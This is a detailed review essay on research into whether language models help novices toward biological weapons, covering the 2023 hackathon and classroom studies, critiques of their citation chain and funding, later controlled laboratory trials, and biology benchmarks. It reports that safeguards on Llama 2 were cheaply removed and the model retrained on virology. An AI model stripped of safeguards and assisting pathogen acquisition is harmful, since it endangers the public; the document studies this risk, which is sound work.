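Esvelt's group ran a larger test that autumn. *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) is about open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model so that anyone can run and alter it. The group recruited 17 people through professional networks around Boston, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The group chose that virus because it is unlikely to cause another severe pandemic, since most people today have some immunity to its descendants.

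Participants put their questions to two versions of Llama 2, at the time the largest open-weight model. "Base" was Meta's own version, with its safeguards. "Spicy" was a version that other developers had trained to answer anything, and that the researchers then trained further on virology papers. Participants had to pose openly as bioterrorists. The researchers reasoned that Base could stand in for a future model with excellent safeguards, because both would refuse an openly malicious request.

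Base almost always refused to help, while Spicy almost always tried. All but one participant found Spicy much more helpful. But none of the 17 participants gathered everything needed for any route to the virus, although one came very close. False answers from the models wasted a lot of the participants' time.

This study's only comparison was between a model with safeguards and the same model without them. It supports the conclusion that safeguards on open-weight models can be removed cheaply. Removing them from Llama 2 cost about $200 and training it on virology cost about $20, compared with the study's estimate of $3 million to $6 million to train such a model from scratch. Hobbyists had removed the safeguards from a smaller version within two days of its release.

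The comparison is nearly useless for measuring novice uplift. A model that answers will always look helpful beside one that refuses, even if a library would have been better than both. Participants also used the two models side by side and searched the web as they went, so it is impossible to tell which source helped them.

When participants missed a key fact, the researchers asked Spicy themselves and got the answer each time. They also reported that Spicy could guide a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user recognised and ignored its errors. However, someone who knows what to ask and which answers are wrong is not a novice.

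Gopal and colleagues concluded that future models would be dangerous if developers released their weights. That conclusion hardly depended on the experiment, because they could have written that future models will be more capable even if Spicy had been no help.

### Sandbrink's taxonomy

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, distinguished language models from what he called biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help design proteins or other agents. He expected language models to widen access to existing capabilities. He expected design tools to mostly help sophisticated groups, including states, and to raise the worst harm that anyone could do. He did not test these predictions experimentally.

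Sandbrink's argument about language models relied on history. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to make biological weapons, and one suggested reason is that its lead scientist misunderstood a basic fact about the agent he was working on. Sandbrink suggested that a chatbot could have corrected him, and made similar suggestions about al-Qaeda and Iraq. He drew partly on *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a book about why weapons programmes fail, and treated the obstacles it describes as problems AI could solve.

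He also took tacit knowledge more seriously than the MIT papers did, by distinguishing between different kinds. An AI model probably can't teach the muscle memory of handling a pipette, but it might well supply the small adjustments that laboratories could write down but never do, or combine knowledge from specialities that one person rarely masters. This seems right, and it means that the need for tacit knowledge doesn't fully answer worries about AI.

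His historical examples are poor evidence about novices. By his own account, Aum's lead scientist was a virologist with a PhD, al-Qaeda's was a microbiologist, and Iraq had a state programme. If a chatbot would have helped them, that is closer to uplift for experts, or at least for scientists working outside their speciality.

Sandbrink wrote that the risks were "still largely speculative" and left open whether current models taught such subjects better than a search engine. In the December 2023 version, he also pointed out that the MIT classroom exercise had no internet-only group and called for studies that included one.

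### 1a3orn follows the footnotes

Other publications soon cited these papers. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some future models would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. The paper, from a think tank called the Centre for the Governance of AI, used biological weapons as one of its main examples.

A pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, looked up every citation in it that concerned biological risk and published the results as *Propaganda or Science* in November 2023. The essay proposes two tests for any claim that open models contribute to bioweapons: whether people could easily get the same information elsewhere, and whether information is the real obstacle. Anyone can read about atomic bombs, for example, but few people can get refined uranium.

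None of the citations passed. Some concerned chemistry systems, but human experts had built much of the skill into those systems. Others led to statements from AI companies. Anthropic had reported that experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and that the models could help a bad actor work faster than with the internet alone. The company thought the effect was probably small but might become serious within two to three years. 1a3orn considered this the best evidence cited, but Anthropic had published only its conclusions, so outsiders could not check them.

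The remaining sources were Sandbrink's article and the MIT classroom exercise. Sandbrink's article also cited the exercise. So did an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and a statement from the think tank Helena that Seger and colleagues also cited. Many of these seemingly independent citations therefore led back to a single one-hour exercise with three groups of students.

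Some of the claims also became stronger when others cited them. The Center for AI Safety cited the exercise to support its statement that chatbots can give step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens, but the students had received links to other people's protocols and hadn't had time to ask for more. Seger and colleagues cited Sandbrink for the idea that AI could help non-experts get biological weapons, although his historical cases were mostly about experts. Esvelt's second study, by Gopal and colleagues, cited Seger and colleagues' policy paper for the point that nobody can stop outsiders from removing safeguards. That policy paper had relied on Esvelt's first study.

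Seger and colleagues had already included the substitution test in their paper's discussion of whether openness helps attackers more than defenders. They listed it as "counterfactual possession", meaning how likely an attacker would be to get the knowledge anyway, but didn't apply it to biology in any detail.

The other test needs more care than 1a3orn gave it. In the essay, 1a3orn supposes that lack of knowledge makes up 0.1% of the difficulty of building a weapon, and infers that AI can remove only that 0.1%. But if an attacker has to succeed at every stage, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. To use invented numbers, if an amateur has a 50% chance of finding the right information and then a 1-in-1,000 chance of managing everything else, the overall chance is 1 in 2,000. Perfect information would raise that to 1 in 1,000, and it would double the overall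 chance however hard the rest was.

That doubling assumes that the two chances are independent, and they probably aren't. Most people who could do the laboratory work can also read the literature, so an AI model helps them much less. The test is good, but it requires evidence about who gets stuck and where, which no paper in the chain had.

### What the grants say

1a3orn observed that Open Philanthropy had funded most of the people in this part of the citation chain, and suggested two possible reasons. The funder may have sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous, and mistakenly paid for studies that couldn't settle the question. Or it may have wanted studies respectable enough to cite in a footnote to a paper calling for a ban. 1a3orn added that the truth might lie somewhere in between.

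The essay puts the funding at about $1.4 million for SecureBio, $77,000 for Sandbrink, half a million dollars for Helena, at least $4 million for the Center for AI Safety and at least $5 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Two of the classroom paper's five authors worked at SecureBio, a non-profit. The SecureBio figure matches a grant from November 2022. The essay leaves out a later grant to SecureBio, which Open Philanthropy first listed at $340,000 and later raised to $570,000. The omission is fair because that grant was for early warning of new pathogens and has little to do with AI.

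In another respect, 1a3orn undercounted. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists four grants totalling $451,571 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for its collaboration with Esvelt's group at MIT. Open Philanthropy also lists a $264,000 gift to the MIT Media Lab for the same group.

The purpose of the money matters more than the amounts. Gopal and colleagues wrote that Open Philanthropy funded their study, and Sandbrink wrote that it funded his doctoral research. Soice and colleagues named no funder, and their one-hour classroom exercise may not have needed one. The November 2022 grant to SecureBio came in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it was hardly meant to pay for alarming papers about chatbots. It's more plausible that Open Philanthropy funded people who were already worried about amateurs causing pandemics, and that they applied this worry to chatbots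 once there were some to test.

### What the defenders said

Many of the replies appeared under the essay. The most common was that 1a3orn had attacked a claim about current models when the policy paper was about future ones. Seger and colleagues had said that existing models had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks. They recommended risk assessments, staged release and government oversight, and didn't call for a ban on existing open models.

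1a3orn partly accepted this but replied that the paper was inconsistent. In a footnote, Seger and colleagues declined to predict how risky the next generation of models would be. But elsewhere they said it was "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to pose specific extreme risks, and they wanted policy to start now. A forecast used to justify a precaution needs support, and a footnote citing a classroom exercise provides very little.

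A co-author of the hackathon paper by Gopal and colleagues made the largest concession, writing that a search-engine control would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it for "various reasons". Without it, the paper didn't establish that open models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The co-author still thought that future models would, and asked sceptics whether they would bet on language models having roughly no effect on biology research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why they expected weapons to be different.

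By late 2026, AI models were designing proteins that worked in laboratory tests, so a sceptic who had bet against this would have been wrong. But helping a biologist counts as uplift for experts. 1a3orn argued separately that most questions a weapon-maker needs to ask are ordinary biology questions. A closed model with good safeguards will answer those too, so keeping the weights private may not prevent much.

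Another commenter thought 1a3orn underrated inconvenience. Information can be public and still be tedious enough to find that many people give up. This is the best objection to the substitution test, and a controlled trial can measure this effect by giving both groups the same amount of time.

A co-author of the policy paper agreed that the criticism of the biological sources was valid. 1a3orn had taken public praise from four policy experts as a sign of the paper's standing. Another commenter pointed out that all four were co-authors, and the co-author who replied added that they hadn't really praised the paper's quality in their posts. Participants in the effective altruism forum's discussion, *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* (2023), were also fairly receptive. The person who started it endorsed the criticism of the evidence but didn't mention Open Philanthropy.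 A commenter objected that the charge against the funder was more important and that people shouldn't stay silent about it.

On that charge, someone who had worked for a year and a half at a different organisation funded by Open Philanthropy said that, as far as they knew, the funder had asked for specific work only once. They guessed that it had never asked for research on open models and biology. They also noted that it had funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher had written a sceptical paper that 1a3orn praised. This testimony counts against the cynical explanation, but less against the selection described earlier, in which a funder picks people who share its worries and never needs to direct their work.

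### Evidence that outsiders can't see

A SecureBio employee, who disclosed being funded by Open Philanthropy, said that people in biosecurity often have evidence they think is too dangerous to publish, such as a realistic way for an amateur to obtain a virus. Their views rest partly on this evidence, so the evidence they publish will look weaker than the evidence they have.

This is probably true, and Gopal and colleagues had good reason to withhold their chat logs and the details of their checklist. They offered an expanded set of logs, case by case, to readers with a legitimate interest. But secret evidence can also be wrong, as the SecureBio employee acknowledged, and fewer people can notice the errors. 1a3orn thought organisations that ask for laws based on secret evidence should be held to a higher standard and should pay trusted opponents to examine it. The employee liked that idea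 but pointed out that democracies already make laws about spying and nuclear weapons partly on secret information.

But secrecy doesn't excuse the missing control group. The researchers could have kept their checklist hidden and reported only how many items were found by people with the model and by people without it. The author who conceded the point said the team might still run a control, because the paper had left out most of the details.

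### The revised hackathon paper

Critics had also noticed that Gopal and colleagues trained Spicy on virology papers before testing it. If those papers supplied the dangerous answers, the experiment partly showed what was in the papers. On 1 November 2023, Gopal and colleagues posted a revised version of their paper. According to 1a3orn, it stated that the extra training had made essentially no difference to the model's behaviour, but reported no experiment comparing the model with and without that training. 1a3orn called this an after-the-fact edit to escape a criticism.

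A more charitable reading of the whole revision is that it was meant to clarify the distinction between current and future models. One of the authors had said that readers were missing this distinction and that the team was making changes to clarify it, and the paper's title now includes the word "future". This explains the new emphasis, but not how the authors knew that the training had no effect. They may have tried both models informally. A proper test would have been easy, since the version without virology training was free to download.

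1a3orn also noted that the new statement weakens the case against open models. If training on virology papers adds little, a developer could leave virology out from the start and release the weights with little worry that someone would add it back. Soice and colleagues had similarly suggested removing dangerous papers from training data. A $20 training run doesn't show whether a more determined effort would succeed. But Gopal and colleagues had written that keeping weights private was the "only way" to prevent mass harm, and their revision gave a reason to doubt that.

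### Into government

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) quotes its warning about models "lowering the barrier to entry" for non-state actors who want biological weapons, a concern very close to novice uplift. The Center for Health Security (2024), the Johns Hopkins center that Open Philanthropy had funded heavily, noted in comments to the government that the order also commissioned a report on open-weight models and singled out the removal of safeguards. NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the Commerce Department, produced the report, which considered two risks to public safety. The first was a lower barrier for non-experts seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The report didn't recommend restricting open weights at that point.

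It is hard to tell how much of this came from the papers. The hackathon paper appeared only days before the order, too late to have shaped it, but the classroom exercise was four months old and could have had an influence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also told Congress that AI models might fill in the missing steps of a biological attack within two to three years, and he had a much larger audience than a preprint. Members of both parties had proposed a bill to study whether AI could help people develop pathogens. The papers did at least give officials and think tanks something to cite.

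*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical paper, cites the classroom exercise, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) cites the hackathon.

### How much the money explains

The idea existed before the funding. The National Academies had studied it for the Pentagon, and Esvelt had built much of his work around it before ChatGPT was released. Open Philanthropy supported the people who turned it into papers about chatbots and the organisations that then cited those papers.

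AI companies paid for similar work, and Anthropic reached a similar conclusion, which makes it less likely that the donor invented the threat model. But Anthropic is an imperfect comparison because it sells access to closed models, could benefit from restrictions on open ones, and kept its evidence private.

1a3orn's most serious charge was that nothing in the citation chain, apart from Anthropic's unseen data, could have led to the conclusion that open models are fine. This is nearly right for the two MIT papers. Their participants could have failed, and those at the hackathon did fail to complete any route, as Gopal and colleagues acknowledged. But no possible result of either study would have counted as no uplift. Sandbrink's article couldn't have produced such a result either, though he at least told readers which experiment was missing.

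The papers therefore showed only that chatbots would discuss dangerous viruses with amateurs and that anyone with a few hundred dollars could remove the safeguards from an open model. Some later claims were more limited. Sandbrink identified the flaw in the classroom exercise, and one of the hackathon paper's authors gave up any claim about current models. The policy recommendations were not scaled back, because they now depended on models that nobody could test yet.

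Open Philanthropy kept funding SecureBio, granting it $4 million over three years in November 2024, a year after the critique. That was nearly three times the size of the first grant (Open Philanthropy, *SecureBio*). When 1a3orn's essay appeared, RAND and Gryphon Scientific were already writing up an experiment that compared teams using the internet alone with teams using the internet and a language model.

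## Controlled trials of whether AI helps novices

RAND and OpenAI published similar experiments in January 2024. Both included a group with only internet access, which the 2023 papers lacked, and people with a chatbot did not do significantly better in either experiment. Two laboratory trials followed, in December 2025 and February 2026, in which people with little or no laboratory experience did the physical work themselves. These four studies are evidence that funded research on AI and bioweapons does not always find danger, because each could have come out either way.

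### Planning on paper

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports RAND's red-team exercise, in which participants played the attackers. Each team planned a hypothetical attack by a non-state group, some using only the internet and others using a language model as well. The plans made with a model were not significantly more workable than those made without one. RAND tried two models, and plans scored slightly lower with one and slightly higher with the other.

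The study is weak evidence about whether AI helps amateurs. *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), the RAND newsletter item that announced the result, described the participants as experts. The participants also used public models with the safeguards on, and refusals hindered them, so the result partly measures how well the safeguards worked. There were only 15 teams of three, and a team's score depended a lot on its members.

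OpenAI ran a larger trial of its own model, GPT-4, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. All participants completed written tasks covering the stages of making a biological threat. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) called this "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

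OpenAI's trial needed no donor, so it is a useful check on RAND's, although a company that sells a model has an obvious interest in finding it harmless. RAND, if anything, had a financial interest in finding the opposite. Open Philanthropy gave it $14 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who assigned the money to biosecurity. The gift was for research and training in general, and it isn't clear whether any of it paid for the red-team study. RAND stated in a later report that donors have no influence over its findings, but most think tanks say something similar and outsiders can't easily check it. Better evidence of RAND's independence is that it published and publicised a result that undercut the 2023 papers, even though it had good reason to stay on friendly terms with Open Philanthropy.

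Some readers made too much of the two results. An online post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, although OpenAI had reported a small effect that it couldn't distinguish from chance. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) warned that both studies had serious limitations and that policymakers should not treat them as conclusive. He was right, if only because both studies tested planning and neither involved laboratory work. People in the effective altruism movement didn't suppress the results. Someone who had shared the earlier, more alarming claims in the movement's newsletter reposted RAND's study because they thought it was important to spread a negative result.

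### Ten employees at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, ran a small trial with real equipment. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The participants had to get a harmless bacterium to produce a human protein, which takes about three days, and each could try twice. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

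On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without had finished. However, Romero-Severson and colleagues had defined success as detecting the protein in the final sample, and one finisher in each group failed that check, leaving three successes with AI and two without. On either measure, the groups differed by one person after two attempts. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour half the time.

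The researchers called the study a pilot with too few participants for a statistical test. An expert also gave hints to people who were stuck, which probably helped the internet group get as far as it did. The researchers' observations are more useful than the score. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model didn't seem to make this mistake, but some users said its long answers slowed them down.

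Romero-Severson and colleagues argued that uplift studies should drop significance tests and focus on describing how people use AI. Description is valuable, but a study without such tests can't produce a null result. They wrote that their results were "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", but the results are equally consistent with no uplift.

The laboratory funded the work from its own research budget and one of its fellowships, and OpenAI provided access to its models. A government laboratory therefore studied the same question that interested the donors, without philanthropic money.

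### Eight weeks in Cambridge

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying biological subjects, so not all were new to biology.

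An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants with AI could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. The organisers blocked AI tools, email and messaging for the internet-only group. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using language models.

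Participants came in four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks and worked alone on five tasks. Three formed the core of the trial because together they resemble the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus was harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that nobody made anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out the method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and try again if they failed.

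Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the number of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
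| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

For the last row, P = 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, checking only for a benefit from AI. This makes a benefit easier to detect, but they still didn't find one.

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059), but people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, which is significant (P = 0.025) without a correction for testing several tasks. AI helped least with assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong materials.

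People with AI also got further before they gave up or ran out of time. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a modest early lead shows up again at each later step. A statistical model that allows for this gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

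Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. As the weeks went by, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

### How much the null result rules out

The finding of "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence that AI doesn't help than it sounds, mainly because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference (its statistical power).

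Because only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, the trial's power was far lower. If AI doubled the odds of success, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%, or nine or ten people out of 77. But with five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant difference, so the trial would usually have missed a real doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues put its power to detect a doubling at about 36%, and a tripling at 73%.

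The plausible effects therefore range from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The trial is evidence against a very large effect, because it would probably have detected a rise in the success rate from one novice in fifteen to one in three.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial. But they did not plan this analysis in advance, and it assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks. The table gives some reason to doubt that assumption, since AI seemed to help with cells but not with DNA.

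A small benefit at each task doesn't necessarily add up to a larger one overall, either. Participants had to succeed with cells before they could try to produce a virus. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at the other two core tasks, about two people in each group would have completed all three. Four people in one group and five in the other did, so the same capable people tended to succeed at all three. Chance largely determined whether a group had four such people or five.

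Some features of the trial probably made AI look less useful than it would be to a determined attacker. It lasted only eight weeks, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have commented on photographs of participants' experiments. But the organisers made the tasks easier for everyone by supplying a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

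### The same models on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published the same month, reported nearly the opposite result. The trial was run by researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and at SecureBio, the non-profit that Open Philanthropy had funded since 2022. In it, 57 people without biological expertise answered difficult questions or wrote code, with or without AI. With AI, their accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

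The participants mostly used the same generation of models as Hong's, so newer AI can't explain the difference. The more likely reason is that the computer trial required only a correct answer, whereas Hong's participants also had to carry the answer out. A commentary from the University of Virginia, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), called the two studies the most rigorous attempts so far to study the subject empirically. Their results are compatible if AI gives novices much better information but a lack of information is only part of what holds them back.

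One task in the computer trial supports this. Both groups received the key scientific paper, and the advantage from AI disappeared. The average score was 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. An accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result harder to interpret, but it suggests that much of the models' value lay in finding the right source.

Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also been tested on. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while some of the novices' tasks allowed hours. The paper went beyond its evidence when it suggested that AI may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, because nobody in the study did any hands-on work. A few paragraphs later, it acknowledged that it was still an open question how the results carry over to a laboratory. Scale AI was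 less careful in its announcement, which opened by saying that AI could sometimes approximate years of biology study in hours.

### Who paid for the Cambridge trial

Hong and colleagues thanked three funders: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies; Sentinel Bio; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, an older American family foundation. Open Philanthropy isn't among them. The Forum had announced the project in its *Latest from the FMF*, describing it as a joint effort with Sentinel Bio.

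It is unclear where Sentinel Bio gets its money. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, calls it a philanthropic fund focused on the governance of biotechnology. Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant* describes a $1,076,000 grant to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security that an unnamed "external donor" made on Sentinel Bio's advice. The fund clearly belongs to the same small field as Open Philanthropy. One of Sentinel Bio's programme officers once held a fellowship at the Johns Hopkins center, whose expansion Open Philanthropy had largely paid for. That doesn't mean they share donors, and without knowing who Sentinel Bio's donors are, it is impossible to say how independent the trial was of effective altruist money.

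The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the trial's ten-member advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it. But the board also reviewed the risks of publishing the results and authorised their release, which gave the two funders a say in whether they were published. Some such review is sensible for a study of dangerous skills, but it would have been more independent without the funders.

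Kathleen Vogel, whose scholarship stresses tacit knowledge, was also on the board, so a critic of the idea that information is the main obstacle had a chance to object to the design. Several people who had warned of the risk earlier also helped. Hong and colleagues thanked staff at SecureBio and Anjali Gopal, lead author of the 2023 hackathon paper, who was by then at Anthropic. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also came from the part of the field that was worried about the risk. According to MATS's *Active Site*, its executive director had earlier worked there on antiviral drugs and on defences against mirror bacteria, a hypothetical and possibly catastrophic form of artificial life.

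None of these people could easily have influenced the result. Hong and colleagues registered the main measure in advance, and the scientists who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI. The researchers lowered the threshold for success at producing a virus after the trial ended, but before anyone had linked results to groups. The findings were neither alarming nor proof of safety.

### Why novices?

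Funders had more influence over the choice of research question. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, put its cost at $1.9 million in an essay for METR (2026), the AI evaluation group where he works. That is about $12,400 per participant and about 3% of what Coefficient Giving spent on biosecurity in 2025. Open Philanthropy's gift to RAND would have paid for seven such trials. Righetti thought the trial should have happened earlier. He blamed the delay on a shortage of people who could run one, since it took a team of four more than a year. He also noted that one widely used set of biology questions for AI models had cost more than the trial.

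The decision to fund trials with novices followed the threat model of the 2023 papers, but it was not the only option. In Transformer's February 2026 report *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, most of the biosecurity experts interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about amateurs. Yet nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of whether AI helps trained scientists.

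The funders' beliefs only partly explain the focus on novices. AI companies had set thresholds in their own safety rules for how much their models could help novices, so they needed to know whether the models were crossing them. Novices are also much easier to study. As Righetti pointed out, experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at a standard procedure, and the work needs closer oversight. These are good reasons to start with novices, but they do not show that novices account for most of the danger, and a reassuring result about novices does not address the experts' main worry.

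### After the null result

Unusually, the Forecasting Research Institute recorded what people believed both before and after they saw the Cambridge result. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

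Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it. They badly overestimated how well beginners would do, perhaps because the work had become easy for them. But they expected AI to raise the figure by only a third, a smaller relative benefit than the other groups expected and close to the trial's pooled estimate.

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the chance that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Sixty-five people answered again after learning the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A drop of that size seems about right for a null result from a trial with low statistical power. It also shows that some experts in this field can become less worried when the evidence is reassuring.

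The researchers who ran the trial were frank about the main result but stressed signs that AI had helped. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for the public, describes a "positive trend" and higher success at nearly every step. It also states that the difference wasn't significant and that the data made a large effect unlikely. Righetti wrote that the trial pointed to a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from AI models' test scores. However, he closed by advising people to spend "less time proving that today's AIs are safe" and more on telling when future ones become dangerous. That is sensible if danger is coming, but it assumes that future evidence will show it.

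AI companies were becoming more cautious at about the same time. Transformer reports that OpenAI described GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, and that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with stronger protections while admitting that it didn't know how test results translated into real-world uplift. Both statements came before the trial's publication. They show that companies were tightening safeguards based on what their models could do in tests, before anyone had shown that the models helped a beginner in a laboratory.

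SecureBio responded to the null result most directly. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, October 2026) argued that a lack of laboratory experience is a poor safeguard because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder, but fewer than one in five managed either of the other core tasks.

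A week later, SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded, which made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those instead. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, compared with 21% by the original count.

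So bad advice from the models probably caused many of the failures that people had blamed on clumsy hands. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect newer models to help more. They gave a specific reason and a testable prediction, without which an appeal to next year's models can keep a worry alive indefinitely. Their recount doesn't establish how much the bad advice hurt the AI group's performance relative to the internet group, which had no such advice and did about equally well.

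Most evidence on newer models so far comes from written tasks rather than laboratory work. In 2026, in tests for its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic had 33 biologists with PhD-level training draw up plans for causing a biological catastrophe. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though no plan was fully workable. This test measured how much AI helps experts with planning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still described the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. Active Site has said it will repeat its trial, and Righetti wants one every six months, but as of early November nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

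Once the forecasters had seen the 2025 result, their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat. If 25% succeeded, against 5% without AI, they would put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.7%. A repeat of the same size would probably detect a difference that large. It would need a little over 300 people in each group, four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

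## Biology tests for AI models

AI companies release new models every few months and have to judge the danger of each. By the time a laboratory trial is published, they have usually replaced the models it tested, so they rely heavily on written tests. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, June 2025) reviewed what eight AI companies had published. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. Open Philanthropy had funded organisations behind all three.

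### Three tests and their makers

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions, 1,520 of them on biology and the rest on chemistry and computer security. Ho and Berg, writing a year later, give 1,273 for biology. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Academics and consultants drew up threat models, then wrote questions about what an attacker might need to know. They left out the most dangerous material and asked about related subjects instead. The whole set cost more than $200,000, or about $50 a question.

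Li and colleagues also tested unlearning, a technique for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Their method cut one small open model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, and lowered its general knowledge score by only 1.5 points. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology, and the method didn't stop people from teaching an open model the same material again.

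The biology questions are mainly about agents that spread from person to person and could cause a pandemic. Some cover anthrax, which doesn't spread that way, but Li and colleagues thought that most of the emerging risk came from transmissible agents. Open Philanthropy had chosen to fund work on a similar category, and the paper's many authors included Esvelt and several people from SecureBio. A test based on past attacks might have included more questions about bacteria and toxins.

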